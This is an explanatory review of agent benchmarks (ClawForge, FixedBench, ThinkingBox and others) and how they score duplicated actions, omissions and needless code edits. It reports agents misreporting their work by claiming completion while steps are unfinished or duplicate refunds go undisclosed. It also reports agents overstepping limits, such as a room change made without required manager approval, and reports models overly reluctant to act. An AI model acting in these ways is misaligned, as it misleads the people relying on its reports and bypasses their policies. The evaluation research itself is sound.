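Each requirement in Agent-Diff specifies a type of record, whether the run should add, delete or update it, the values its fields should have, and how many records should match. In one task, a user has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy, then read the other and tag it if it mentions Argentina. The test therefore requires one particular deletion and one particular update. If the agent deletes the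 properly filed copy instead, the required deletion is missing and the run includes a deletion that matches no requirement.

Any unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero. A run that meets eight of ten requirements but also deletes an unrelated record gets 0. The tester can exempt fields that change harmlessly, such as the time of the last update. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed these exemptions by hand.

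Under this system, the Berlin task would need only two requirements, one new handoff file and one new meeting. An agent that changes nothing would score 0 out of 2, so it would no longer get points for doing nothing. An agent that rebuilds everything would also score 0, because no requirement accounts for the extra board task. An agent that forgets the file would score 1, and one that does the task correctly would score 2. The rule penalizes duplicates much more heavily than equal weights do, but it gives the same zero to an agent that did all the required work plus one extra change and an agent that did nothing. Publishing the list of changes with the score lets readers tell them apart.

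The choice of score can also affect an experiment's apparent result. When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents documentation for the relevant service, the share of tasks completed without errors or side effects rose by 7.0 percentage points. The score based on individual requirements rose by only 2.4 points, too little to be confident of any improvement. The researchers suggest that documentation helped agents finish simpler tasks but did less for tasks with many requirements.

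ThinkingBox, the benchmark in Microsoft's post, has 507 business tasks and often compares the whole database with the expected one. In one task, a traveler wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests, and the support ticket is open. An agent might tell the traveler that it has added the request while the list is still empty. The agent passes only if the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved with the right resolution.

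The test computes a hash of each database, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes, and requires the two codes to match. The codes differ if a request is missing, if there is a second request, or if another customer's booking is updated, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each error. A judge model also checks whether the reply tells the traveler that the preference is subject to availability, because an agent can say this in many valid ways.

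A hash doesn't show which record is wrong, so the tester still needs the records to diagnose a failure. A hash comparison also fails on any difference, even in a timestamp or the wording of a request, unless the tester removes such differences first. Because it covers only the state at the end of the run, it can't detect a duplicate that the agent has removed without a trace.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper on ThinkingBox, express the verdict as a product:

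*V* = *c₁* × *c₂* × … × *cₘ*,

where each check *c* is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed check makes the whole result zero. One type of task is close to the release example. An employee asks to join the remaining onboarding courses, and the agent has to see which ones the employee is already enrolled in, add the missing ones and keep the support ticket pending. The checks reject both a duplicate enrollment and a ticket that the agent closes too early. According to Li, Ko and colleagues, the tests in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, likewise accept different correct solutions while detecting unintended changes.

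Extra changes are common in benchmarks that check for them. *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a later Microsoft post, analyzes 79,853 failed ThinkingBox runs by 12 models. In 43.30% of them the agent made a change that nobody had asked for, and in 25.36% it did not make a required change. One run can have both problems, and many of the unrequested changes were not duplicates. In one task, for example, an agent often moved a traveler from a suite to a deluxe room without the manager's approval that company policy required. About two thirds of the failed runs looked complete: the agent had made at least one write, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and its final message signaled that the work was done.

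Comparing databases helps only if the comparison covers the right tables. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for harm in recorded runs by comparing saved copies of AppWorld's databases. Their first version skipped large tables, so it missed a change to a shopping cart, and empty copies made records seem to have vanished. They found these defects by testing the method on known cases. A benchmark designer can do the same by creating a duplicate of every type of artifact and confirming that the checks fail each time.

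### A refund that goes out twice

The same problem can affect an established benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service with a user who can also act in the shared environment. Trofimov and Novikov report that *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a 2026 paper by Mohammadi and colleagues on agents that crash during tool use, found that the benchmark's scorer accepts a duplicated refund. Mohammadi and colleagues also found in 30 live runs that an agent can report completion without disclosing duplicated effects.

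A final-state check can miss a second refund. In a simplified case, a customer returns a $40 item and the agent requests a refund. The connection drops before the response arrives, so the agent requests the refund again, and the payment company carries out both requests. The order's status in the store's database changes from "returned" to "refunded" after the first request and stays there after the second. A test that checks whether the status is "refunded" passes, although the customer has received $80.

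The test would fail this run if it also compared the customer's balance or the list of payments. Checking only the balance would miss the mistake if the agent later restored the correct balance by charging the customer $40. Li's LIMBO counts effects that the agent later undid, so it grades such runs from a ledger.

Pysklo and colleagues write that the original τ-bench compares the database with an annotated goal but doesn't check whether the agent changed unrelated records. Li, Ko and colleagues classify the side-effect checks in τ-bench and τ²-bench as partial or indirect. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't make duplicate payments.

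### When two artifacts are the same

To count duplicates, a tester has to decide which artifacts are the same. Titles are a poor guide because an agent that hasn't seen the existing task will probably give its own task a different title. Comparing every field has the same weakness. In Trofimov and Novikov's AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-20b made 13 writes that created copies of one address under new names. A comparison of every field missed them. A looser comparison that ignored the name and street caught them, but it would also have treated a customer's home and office as the same address.

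A better definition starts from what the user needs. In the version 2.4 example, the user needs one board task that tracks the release, so any task that does this counts, whatever its title. If *r* is the number of artifacts required and *k* is the number that serve the purpose at the end of the run, the work is incomplete when *k* < *r* and contains a duplicate when *k* > *r*. For emails and payments, *k* should come from the ledger, as in Li's count of effects.

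The completion check and the duplicate guard can use different matching rules. The completion check should be strict, because a release task with the wrong version number doesn't fulfill the request. The duplicate guard should be looser, because a second release task clutters the board even if its due date is wrong. For borderline cases, the tester can ask a person, or ask a judge model a narrow question, such as whether two tasks describe the same piece of work, and then check a sample of its answers.

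Deciding in advance how to identify each type of artifact also leaves gaps, because some types may be overlooked. The platform in *Agent Mesh* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to one another, gives each recovery action a key made from the failure, the strategy and its version, and the budget. This prevented duplicate recovery actions, but the duplicate effects that the study measured were in event logs outside the agents' workspace, for which nobody had defined a key. A closed-world rule helps because it flags any unexpected artifact, even if nobody has defined what counts as a copy of it.

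Some repeats are necessary. In Trofimov and Novikov's runs, agents sometimes cleared a shopping cart after adding a product, had an order rejected, and then had to add the same product again for the next order. A rule that blocked every repeated call would have stopped them from completing the purchase. The task requires one order, so a check should count orders rather than additions to the cart. Trofimov and Novikov similarly treat adding a different product to the cart as harmful only if the agent then buys it.

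## What ClawForge found, and how far its numbers can be trusted

Lai and colleagues tested seven models that were available in early 2026 on the 362 tasks in ClawForge's 17 scenarios. Each model ran each task once, with a limit of 25 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best strict accuracy, passing every required check in 45.3% of tasks. The models differ more on particular kinds of task than in their overall scores, which are fairly close together.

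| Model | Strict accuracy, all tasks | Partial credit, all tasks | Duplicate avoidance | Gap completion | State repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 0.787 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 0.747 | 100.0% | 78.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 0.808 | 100.0% | 53.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 0.824 | 95.0% | 51.9% | 13.0% |
| o3 | 39.5% | 0.807 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
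| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 0.788 | 95.0% | 42.3% | 26.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 0.740 | 95.0% | 26.9% | 18.5% |

The last three columns show strict accuracy in three of the benchmark's six ability categories. Among the scenarios in these categories, scores on Interrupted Workflow Resume, which tests gap completion, range from 17% to 90%. Scores on Wrong-State Replacement, where the agent has to retire an outdated task and create the right one, range from 0% to 17%.

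### Leaving finished work alone and finishing around it

The favorable duplicate-avoidance scores cover only two scenarios, and the agent has little to do in either. In Already Done Skip, the setup is already complete, and the only write action the agent needs to take is sending a recap email. In Duplicate Avoidance, the agent adds one calendar event. In task 123, for example, a board task and a recurring daily check for London already exist, and the agent has to read the weather forecast and book either a "primary" or a "backup" review. Most of the required state exists before the run begins, so an agent that does very little is already close to passing.

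Gap-completion tasks leave more room for error because the agent has to preserve some artifacts and create others. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the rest. It will pass 90% of tasks that have one requirement, but only 59% of tasks that have five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Wrong-State Replacement also requires the agent to change an existing artifact, so a policy of never touching existing artifacts, which works well when they are all correct, fails whenever one is stale.

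Many tasks outside the duplicate-avoidance category also have duplicate guards. Lai and colleagues don't report how often those guards failed, so the 95% to 100% scores don't measure how often the models duplicated work across the whole benchmark.

### The New York release

Task 307, the published example of Interrupted Workflow Resume, is about a release in New York. The board already has a task for the next step, the calendar has a meeting, and a file contains draft review notes. The handoff file and a recap email to the manager are missing. According to the instruction, the work "already has pieces in place", and the agent should check the current model, the board and the calendar, "finish the missing handoff file", send the recap and "leave the existing setup alone".

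The reference run has eight commands:

1. Look up the workspace's current model.
2. List the pending board tasks.
3. Search the tasks for "New York release".
4. List the calendar events.
5. View today's events.
6. Read the review notes.
7. Create the handoff file.
8. Send the recap email.

The first six are reads and the last two are writes. To pass, the agent has to keep the existing task and meeting without duplicating either, and it has to create the file and send the email.

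Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of the tasks in this scenario and Kimi-K2.5 passed 17%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a model "inspects existing state before acting". They say models that skip this step tend to create the task and the meeting again, which trips the duplicate guard even if the rest of their work is correct.

### Does looking first explain the gap?

This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as part of a case study and does not test it. The paper does not report how many runs read the board and the calendar before their first write. ClawForge records every command, so the existing data would be enough to count those runs and compare their pass rate with that of the others. The paper also reports no ablation, an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the rest the same, which would be a stronger test. For example, the harness could give every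 model a list of the existing artifacts at the start. If a failure to look causes the gap, the list should close most of it.

The instruction for task 307 also makes checking the existing work less important than the explanation suggests. An agent could meet all the published conditions by creating the handoff file and sending the email without reading anything. The instruction explicitly asks the agent to leave the existing setup alone, so an agent that created a second board task would be disregarding it. Checking may still help, since an agent that sees the task on the board is less likely to misread "the next step" as something to create. But the failures could have other causes, such as forgetting the email or mistaking the draft notes for the handoff file.

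The scores on similar tasks provide a further check. ClawForge doesn't list the number of tasks in each scenario, but it can be inferred from the numbering of the published examples. The examples for Already Done Skip, Wrong-State Replacement, Interrupted Workflow Resume and the scenario after it are tasks 251, 261, 307 and 337. If each example is the first task of its scenario, the first three scenarios contain 10, 46 and 30 tasks. The percentages fit these sizes, since 27 of 30 is 90% and 8 of 46 is 17.4%, the best replacement score in the text. The same reasoning gives 10 tasks for Duplicate Avoidance, 22 for the two other gap-completion scenarios and 46 for State Repair, the other scenario with a stale task. The table shows the number of tasks each model passed if these inferences are right.

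| Model | Interrupted Workflow Resume (of 30) | Other gap-completion tasks (of 22) | State Repair scenario (of 46) | Wrong-State Replacement (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 14 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
| o3 | 14 | 12 | 28 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 0 |

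The two Claude models are far ahead on Interrupted Workflow Resume, but not on the other gap-completion tasks, where GPT-5.3-Codex did best. In the published examples of those tasks, agents also fail if they rebuild existing work. If the GPT models generally created things without checking what already existed, they should have fallen behind there too. GPT-5.3-Codex also passed all of the Duplicate Avoidance tasks, which is unlikely for a model that habitually rebuilds everything. With only 22 tasks, a difference of two or three means little. Still, the Claude models' lead seems to depend on something particular to the resume tasks, such as their wording or their combination of missing pieces.

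Evidence from later models also suggests that reading the existing records before acting is not enough to prevent errors. In July 2026 the AI data company Toloka compared two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, with GPT-5.5 on 711 business tasks. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that the newer models left the database in the correct final state less often, by 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points depending on the version and settings. The share of runs with extra records rose by 2.6 to 4.3 points. Yet some configurations of the newer models read slightly more than GPT-5.5 before their first write, while others read slightly less. The newer models also checked the affected record more often after their last write.

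Toloka reviewed all 153 tasks where the models' reliability differed strongly. Where GPT-5.6 did worse, about two thirds of the failures involved an unnecessary action or a wrong value, and almost none came from failing to find information. The tasks and models differ from ClawForge's, and the two model generations ran months apart, so hidden changes in the providers' services could have contributed to the differences. But the study shows that agents can find the right records and still create something they shouldn't.

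### How the runs failed

Lai and colleagues describe five recurring patterns of failure:

- **Early breakdown:** the agent picks the wrong option or the wrong object before it has changed anything important.
- **Incomplete closure:** the agent does most of the work correctly but leaves out a final step, such as the recap email.
- **Stale-state mishandling:** the agent overwrites something valid, or adds new work while leaving outdated work in place.
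- **Hallucinated completion:** the agent stops after part of the repair and behaves as if the task were finished.
- **Excess-step inefficiency:** the agent uses many extra steps without getting much closer to the goal.

The categories overlap. For example, an agent that retires a stale task but stops before creating the replacement has both left out a step and treated unfinished work as finished. The paper does not report how many failures belong to each category, so readers can't tell from the list which problem is most common.

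Partial credit gives some indication of how close failed runs came to success. GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest partial credit but ranks fourth on strict accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on strict accuracy, though four other models have higher partial credit. Lai and colleagues conclude that many failures were near misses, which seems more true of some models than others. If every passing run earned full marks, failed runs in the state-repair category averaged about 0.63 for GPT-5.3-Codex but only about 0.29 for each Claude model, so the Claude models' failures there were usually not near misses.

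GPT-5.2's failed gap-completion runs earned about 0.79 on average by the same calculation. As in the Berlin example, a near miss like this could be either a duplicate or an omission.

### How many steps the models used

The Claude models generally took more steps than the GPT models, as the averages for tasks with six-command and nine-command reference runs show:

| Model | Six-command tasks: passed | Six-command tasks: average steps | Nine-command tasks: passed | Nine-command tasks: average steps |
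|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.1% | 16.6 | 37.5% | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 14.5 | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.1% | 8.1 | 37.5% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 42.6% | 6.6 | 34.7% | 8.1 |

On the longer tasks, GPT-5.4 passed as often as the Claude models in a little over half as many steps. Lai and colleagues found that the extra steps were often repeated lookups or further changes that didn't improve the result. This seems to conflict with their account of task 307, where the Claude models succeed because they look around. Both could be true, since an agent can make one useful check and several useless ones. The averages don't separate reads from writes, so they can't show how much of the extra activity was inspection.

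Lai and colleagues advise caution in comparing the Claude models' step counts with those of the other models, because they combined the Claude counts from partly overlapping sets of runs.

The step limit could lower scores in a rerun. The paper allows 25 steps, but the example in the repository allows only 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.7 steps on tasks with a seven-command reference run, so a 20-step limit would cut off at least some runs that fit within 25. Any resulting drop in score would come from the shorter limit, not from how the model handles existing work.

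### Small samples and tables that disagree

Lai and colleagues give no confidence intervals and present the study as a test of the benchmark rather than a statistical comparison of similar models. The inferred task counts are enough to calculate rough intervals. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is the range of underlying pass rates reasonably compatible with the observed result.

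| Result | Tasks passed (inferred) | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Interrupted Workflow Resume | 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Interrupted Workflow Resume | 5 of 30 | 7% to 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Wrong-State Replacement | 8 of 46 | 9% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Already Done Skip | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 on the resume tasks is much too large to be due to chance. The perfect score on Already Done Skip is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that fails one such task in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. Small differences in the overall ranking are also unreliable, such as that between GPT-5.4, with 148 passes, and GPT-5.3-Codex, with 147.

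These intervals are probably too narrow for judging how a model would do on new kinds of work. The 30 resume tasks come from one template, so a phrase that leads a model to make a mistake in one task may do the same in many others. Toloka handled both problems more carefully. It ran every task five times and averaged each task's results. It also grouped similar tasks into 86 families and recalculated its intervals by resampling whole families.

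The published tables are also inconsistent about o3. In one, o3 scores 95% on the duplicate-avoidance category, or 19 of 20 tasks. In another, it scores 90% on Already Done Skip and 80% on Duplicate Avoidance, which together would be 17 of 20. Its overall accuracy of 39.5% matches 19. Its partial credit matches 17, because o3 lost exactly three times as many points in this category as each model with a single failure. The tables may combine two versions of o3's results. A difference of two tasks hardly affects the benchmark's conclusions, but anyone comparing o3 with another model should check the original runs.

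Failures in the model providers' services also make the results less certain. ClawForge counts tasks that failed because of a provider and tasks in which a provider disrupted the run, for example by filtering a response. Lai and colleagues say these counts help readers judge whether a comparison is fair, but their paper doesn't report the counts.

### Requirements that the instruction leaves out

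Release Gate is among the hardest scenarios, with scores from 3% to 17%. Lai and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in resolving conflicts with existing state. But the starting state in the published example contains no release artifacts, so nothing in it conflicts with the request. The agent has to create a handoff file, a board task and a meeting for a release in Singapore. It also has to switch the workspace to a specific older Claude model, although the instruction only asks it to "confirm the current model".

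An agent that follows the instruction exactly will look up the current model, leave it unchanged and fail. Lai and colleagues call the required model a hidden constraint, and nothing in their description of the task would let an agent infer it. By contrast, the published example of Release Recovery Runbook names the required model. The low Release Gate scores may therefore mostly reflect a requirement that agents couldn't have known about.

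Every model passed at least one Release Gate task, so some of the other instructions may name the model. Anyone can check this in the public repository. If Release Gate has 30 tasks, as the numbering suggests, leaving it out raises each model's overall accuracy by only two or three percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex moves just ahead of GPT-5.4, and the other rankings don't change.

The Wrong-State Replacement scores are open to a similar question. Task 153, a State Repair task about a release in Boston, starts with the same kind of stale board task as the Seattle example. It requires the same three changes plus a handoff file, so if anything it should be harder. Yet by the inferred counts, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26 of the 46 State Repair tasks and only one of the 46 Wrong-State Replacement tasks, while o3 passed 28 and three.

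The wording or the checks may explain this difference, but a general inability to recognize or retire stale work can't. In the Seattle reference run, the new task and meeting titles both contain "replacement", while the Boston titles are `Boston release follow-through` and `Boston release sync`. If the checks require "replacement" in the title, an agent that sensibly names its task "Seattle release next step" will fail. This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't specify how the checks identify a replacement. Until someone examines the checks, the scores of 0% to 17% are weak evidence that models can't replace outdated work.

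### Results for later models

ClawForge's scores cover models from early 2026 and earlier. Lai and colleagues describe the results in their repository as a snapshot rather than a live leaderboard, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from late 2026. Newer models may do much better, although a hidden requirement would limit even a perfect agent's score.

A newer benchmark, *SWE-Residual* (2026), avoids some of these problems by using work that another agent left behind. For its command-line tasks, the researchers record one agent's commands, replay them on a fresh machine, and save the resulting files and running programs. Each new run starts from its own copy of that state. The next agent receives the original request without handoff notes or test feedback, so it isn't told what is finished or what to leave alone. The researchers confirm that each saved state works before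 using it, and they don't count infrastructure or testing errors as failed attempts.

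## Weighing needless action against unfinished work

A benchmark needs to include both finished and unfinished work, and to count both duplicate actions and work left undone. Otherwise an agent could avoid every counted mistake by never acting or by always acting. ClawForge's strict scoring counts both kinds of mistake within a single task. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores them separately, because counting duplicates alone would reward a model that never resolves anything. The tester still has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

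### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose an agent can't tell for certain whether a piece of work exists. Let *p* be the probability that the work is missing, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *M* the cost of an omission. If the agent acts, it creates a duplicate with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*D*. If it holds back, the expected cost is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

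(1 − *p*)*D* < *pM*, which means *p* > *D*/(*D* + *M*).

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives this threshold for any choice between acting and holding back. If a duplicate is nine times as bad as an omission (*D* = 9, *M* = 1), the agent should act only if it is more than 90% sure that the work is missing.

The table applies the rule to a payment and a reminder, using made-up costs and an agent that is 60% sure that neither has gone out yet.

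| | Payment | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a duplicate (*D*) | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of an omission (*M*) | 1 | 9 |
| Act only if *p* exceeds | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of acting at *p* = 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected cost of holding back at *p* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Better choice | Hold back | Send it |

With the same evidence, the agent should hold back the payment and send the reminder. The payment can usually go out tomorrow, while a second one may be hard to recover. A second reminder is a small annoyance, but without any reminder the user may miss the meeting. Which mistake is worse also depends on the circumstances. For example, missing a tax deadline may be worse than paying twice and waiting for a refund.

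An agent can often check whether an action has already been done before deciding whether to take it. A check that was always right would remove an expected loss of 0.6 for the payment and 0.4 for the reminder. Listing recent payments usually adds a far smaller loss than that, so the threshold matters most when a check is impossible, slow or inconclusive.

A tester can also tell the agent how heavily each kind of mistake counts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this for question answering, with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which matches the payment example. If the instruction leaves out this weighting, a cautious agent and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly, and their ranking depends on which mistakes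 the tester happened to weigh more heavily.

Telling a model the penalties may not be enough. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for errors rose, models kept answering hard questions even when their stated confidence made it better to abstain. The experiment tested question answering rather than agents. The paper describes a workaround in which ordinary software decides whether to abstain by comparing the model's stated confidence with a threshold, which can only work well if that confidence is accurate.

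### Bug reports for working code

FixedBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tests the choice between acting and abstaining (making no change) on software. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with the developers' own fix and with tests that check whether the bug is gone. FixedBench hands agents these reports in three situations:

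| Starting code | How the researchers made it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | They kept the original code, including the bug | Fix the bug |
| Partly fixed | They applied a failed fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano | Repair what is still wrong |
| Fixed | They applied the developers' fix | Leave the code alone |

The case where the bug is already fixed is realistic because several users often report the same bug. An older study cited in the paper found that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

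The main experiment has 200 tasks in which the bug has already been fixed. An agent passes if it leaves the executable code unchanged, though it may edit comments and documentation or add a test to record that the bug is gone. Given only the bug report, the five models changed working code in 35% to 65% of tasks.

The researchers then tried four prompts on two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The first was the bug report alone. The second asked the agent to edit the code to address the report. The third told it to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The fourth, called "abstain or fix", told it to reproduce the bug, then either fix it or, if the bug was gone, report that and make no changes. The table shows how often each model correctly left code unchanged when the bug had already been fixed. In the last two columns, the agent had no revision history and had to install the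 software it needed to run tests.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6, no history or setup | GPT-5.4 mini, no history or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 65.5% | 47.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference for Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, since it continues "Then fix the issue and verify the reproduction now fails", which implies that there is something to fix.

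Removing the revision history and the working setup lowered Sonnet's correct abstention rate only about half as much with the abstain-or-fix prompt as with the plain bug report. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could therefore often confirm a fix without the history or setup if the prompt told them to check. When the code already included a test for the reported bug, correct abstention with the plain bug report also rose, to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

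More reasoning had little effect. At four increasing levels of effort, GPT-5.4 mini left already fixed code alone in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of tasks, but the increase was not statistically significant. The main experiment also used the highest level and got 60.5%, so two measurements at the same setting differed by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 between the lowest and highest levels.

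### Recognizing the fix and editing anyway

To find out what led to the needless edits, the researchers read 50 transcripts of Sonnet's runs and defined ten kinds of behavior, such as checking the revision history or adding a test. GPT-5.4 then labeled every run based on the run's tool calls and their outputs. On 50 runs that people also labeled, 80.5% of GPT-5.4's labels matched theirs, and it found 75.0% of the labels they gave.

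With only the bug report, Sonnet had checked the revision history in 63.8% of the runs in which it left the code alone, but in only 31.4% of those with a needless edit. It had reproduced the bug, or tried to, before editing in 49.2% and 30.0% of these runs. These differences don't prove that checking led to restraint, because some fixes may simply be easier to find and to recognize. Comparing the prompts gives stronger evidence, since the tasks are the same under each one:

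| Prompt (Sonnet 4.6) | Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | Recognized that the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

In about a quarter of the runs where Sonnet edited the code after receiving the plain bug report, it had acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. The reproduce prompt led it to recognize this more often, but it edited the code about as often as before. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, it recognized hardly any more fixes but left the code alone far more often. An agent therefore needs to know that the bug is gone and that making no change counts as success.

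In 87.1% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet fixed a similar issue instead of the reported one, and in 47.1% it made a change that had no effect on how the code behaved. The 47.1% figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 used that label more often than the human readers did. Sonnet added a test, which is a harmless way to contribute, in 69.2% of the runs where it left the code alone and 41.4% of the runs with needless edits.

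### Partly fixed code

The abstain-or-fix prompt looks like a clear improvement except when the code is only partly fixed. On 150 such tasks, all of which required an edit, Sonnet edited the code in 29.3% and GPT-5.4 mini in about 23% when given only the bug report. (The paper's text gives 23.7%, but its table implies 22.7%.) With the abstain-or-fix prompt, these rates fell to 18.7% and 6.4%.

A simple way to combine the two tests is to average the share of fully fixed code that an agent leaves alone with the share of partly fixed code that it edits. An agent that always edits or never edits scores 50%.

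| Agent and prompt | Left fixed code alone | Edited partly fixed code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 29.3% | 47.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 18.7% | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 22.7% | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 6.4% | 47.5 |
| An agent that never edits | 100% | 0% | 50.0 |

By this measure, neither model did better than an agent that does nothing. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited 35.0% of the fixed code and 29.3% of the partly fixed code, so it was slightly more likely to change working code than code that still needed fixing.

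The average gives a missed repair the same weight as a pointless edit, although the missed repair may matter more. It also combines different samples of tasks. The partly fixed set was much harder, since Sonnet resolved only 27.3% of its bugs when starting from the untouched code, compared with 72.0% in the main set. If all 150 partly fixed tasks came from the main 200, Sonnet should have resolved at least 94 of them, or 63%. Many of the 150 therefore probably came from elsewhere in SWE-bench Verified.

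The edit rates also include edits that don't fix the bug. Sonnet resolved only 8.7% of the partly fixed tasks with the plain bug report and 6.0% with the abstain-or-fix prompt, while GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3% and 2.9%, respectively. Using these resolution rates instead of the edit rates would lower the models' averages further, while the agent that never edits would stay at 50.

The models did much better when the choice was between fixed and untouched code. The abstain-or-fix prompt didn't reduce the share of untouched bugs they resolved, which was 72.5% for Sonnet and 65.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Averaging that share with correct abstention on fixed code gives 76.5 and 77.0, well above 50. A benchmark with only these two starting states would have made the prompt look like a complete solution. Problems appear when an earlier attempt looks plausible but doesn't work, which is common in half-finished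 tasks.

### Action bias

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* attributes the needless edits to an action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right. The researchers suggest that this bias comes from training, because most training tasks for coding agents require a code change. That is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. Following instructions could also explain part of the result, since a bug report implies a request for a fix and two of the prompts explicitly ask for an edit or a fix.

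The agents usually left partly fixed code unchanged, which doesn't fit a general urge to edit, and the way agents carry out real fixes doesn't fit it well either. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful fixes by 18 models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own fixes. A more thorough check, which also compared how the code behaved, found slightly less unneeded code in the developers' fixes. Agents therefore seem to add about as much needless code as people do when there is a bug to fix, and the larger problem is deciding whether to change anything at all.

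Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate two reasons for a bad decision. A model may be unable to tell when action is needed, which is a problem of sensitivity. It may also be able to tell, but be too eager or too reluctant to act, which is a problem of criterion. If *H* is the share of cases needing action in which the model acts, and *F* is the share of other cases in which it acts, the standard formulas are

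*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better sensitivity, and a positive *c* means reluctance to act.

The formulas give a *d′* slightly below zero for both models on FixedBench's fixed and partly fixed code, with or without the abstain-or-fix prompt. With the prompt, *c* rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 for Sonnet and to 1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. On these tasks, the prompt mostly made the models more reluctant to edit, without making them much better at telling which code needed editing. This is a rough estimate because the samples differ.

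Dong and colleagues also found that not all models are eager to act. They asked 44 open models yes-or-no questions about everyday tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Among the 21 models whose criterion for saying yes they could estimate well, 18 were too reluctant to say it. For a few models, this was mostly a preference for the word "no". The result doesn't contradict FixedBench, because a short question about a humidifier is very different from a coding task in which an agent can run dozens of commands. But it does mean that testers shouldn't assume a new model will be too eager or too reluctant to act.

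### Needless edits to correct pull requests

FixedBench's models date from early 2026, but newer ones also change code that has nothing wrong with it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave three Claude models 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Wynter had planted defects in 25 of them and left five correct. The agents had to review each change, fix any problems it introduced and keep their edits small. Each model reviewed each correct pull request five times, with these results:

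| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

In another setup, a commercial program called CodeAssure checked each pull request against the project's rules, and the agent had to fix whatever it reported. CodeAssure found nothing to fix in the correct pull requests, and the agents changed no code in any of the 75 runs.

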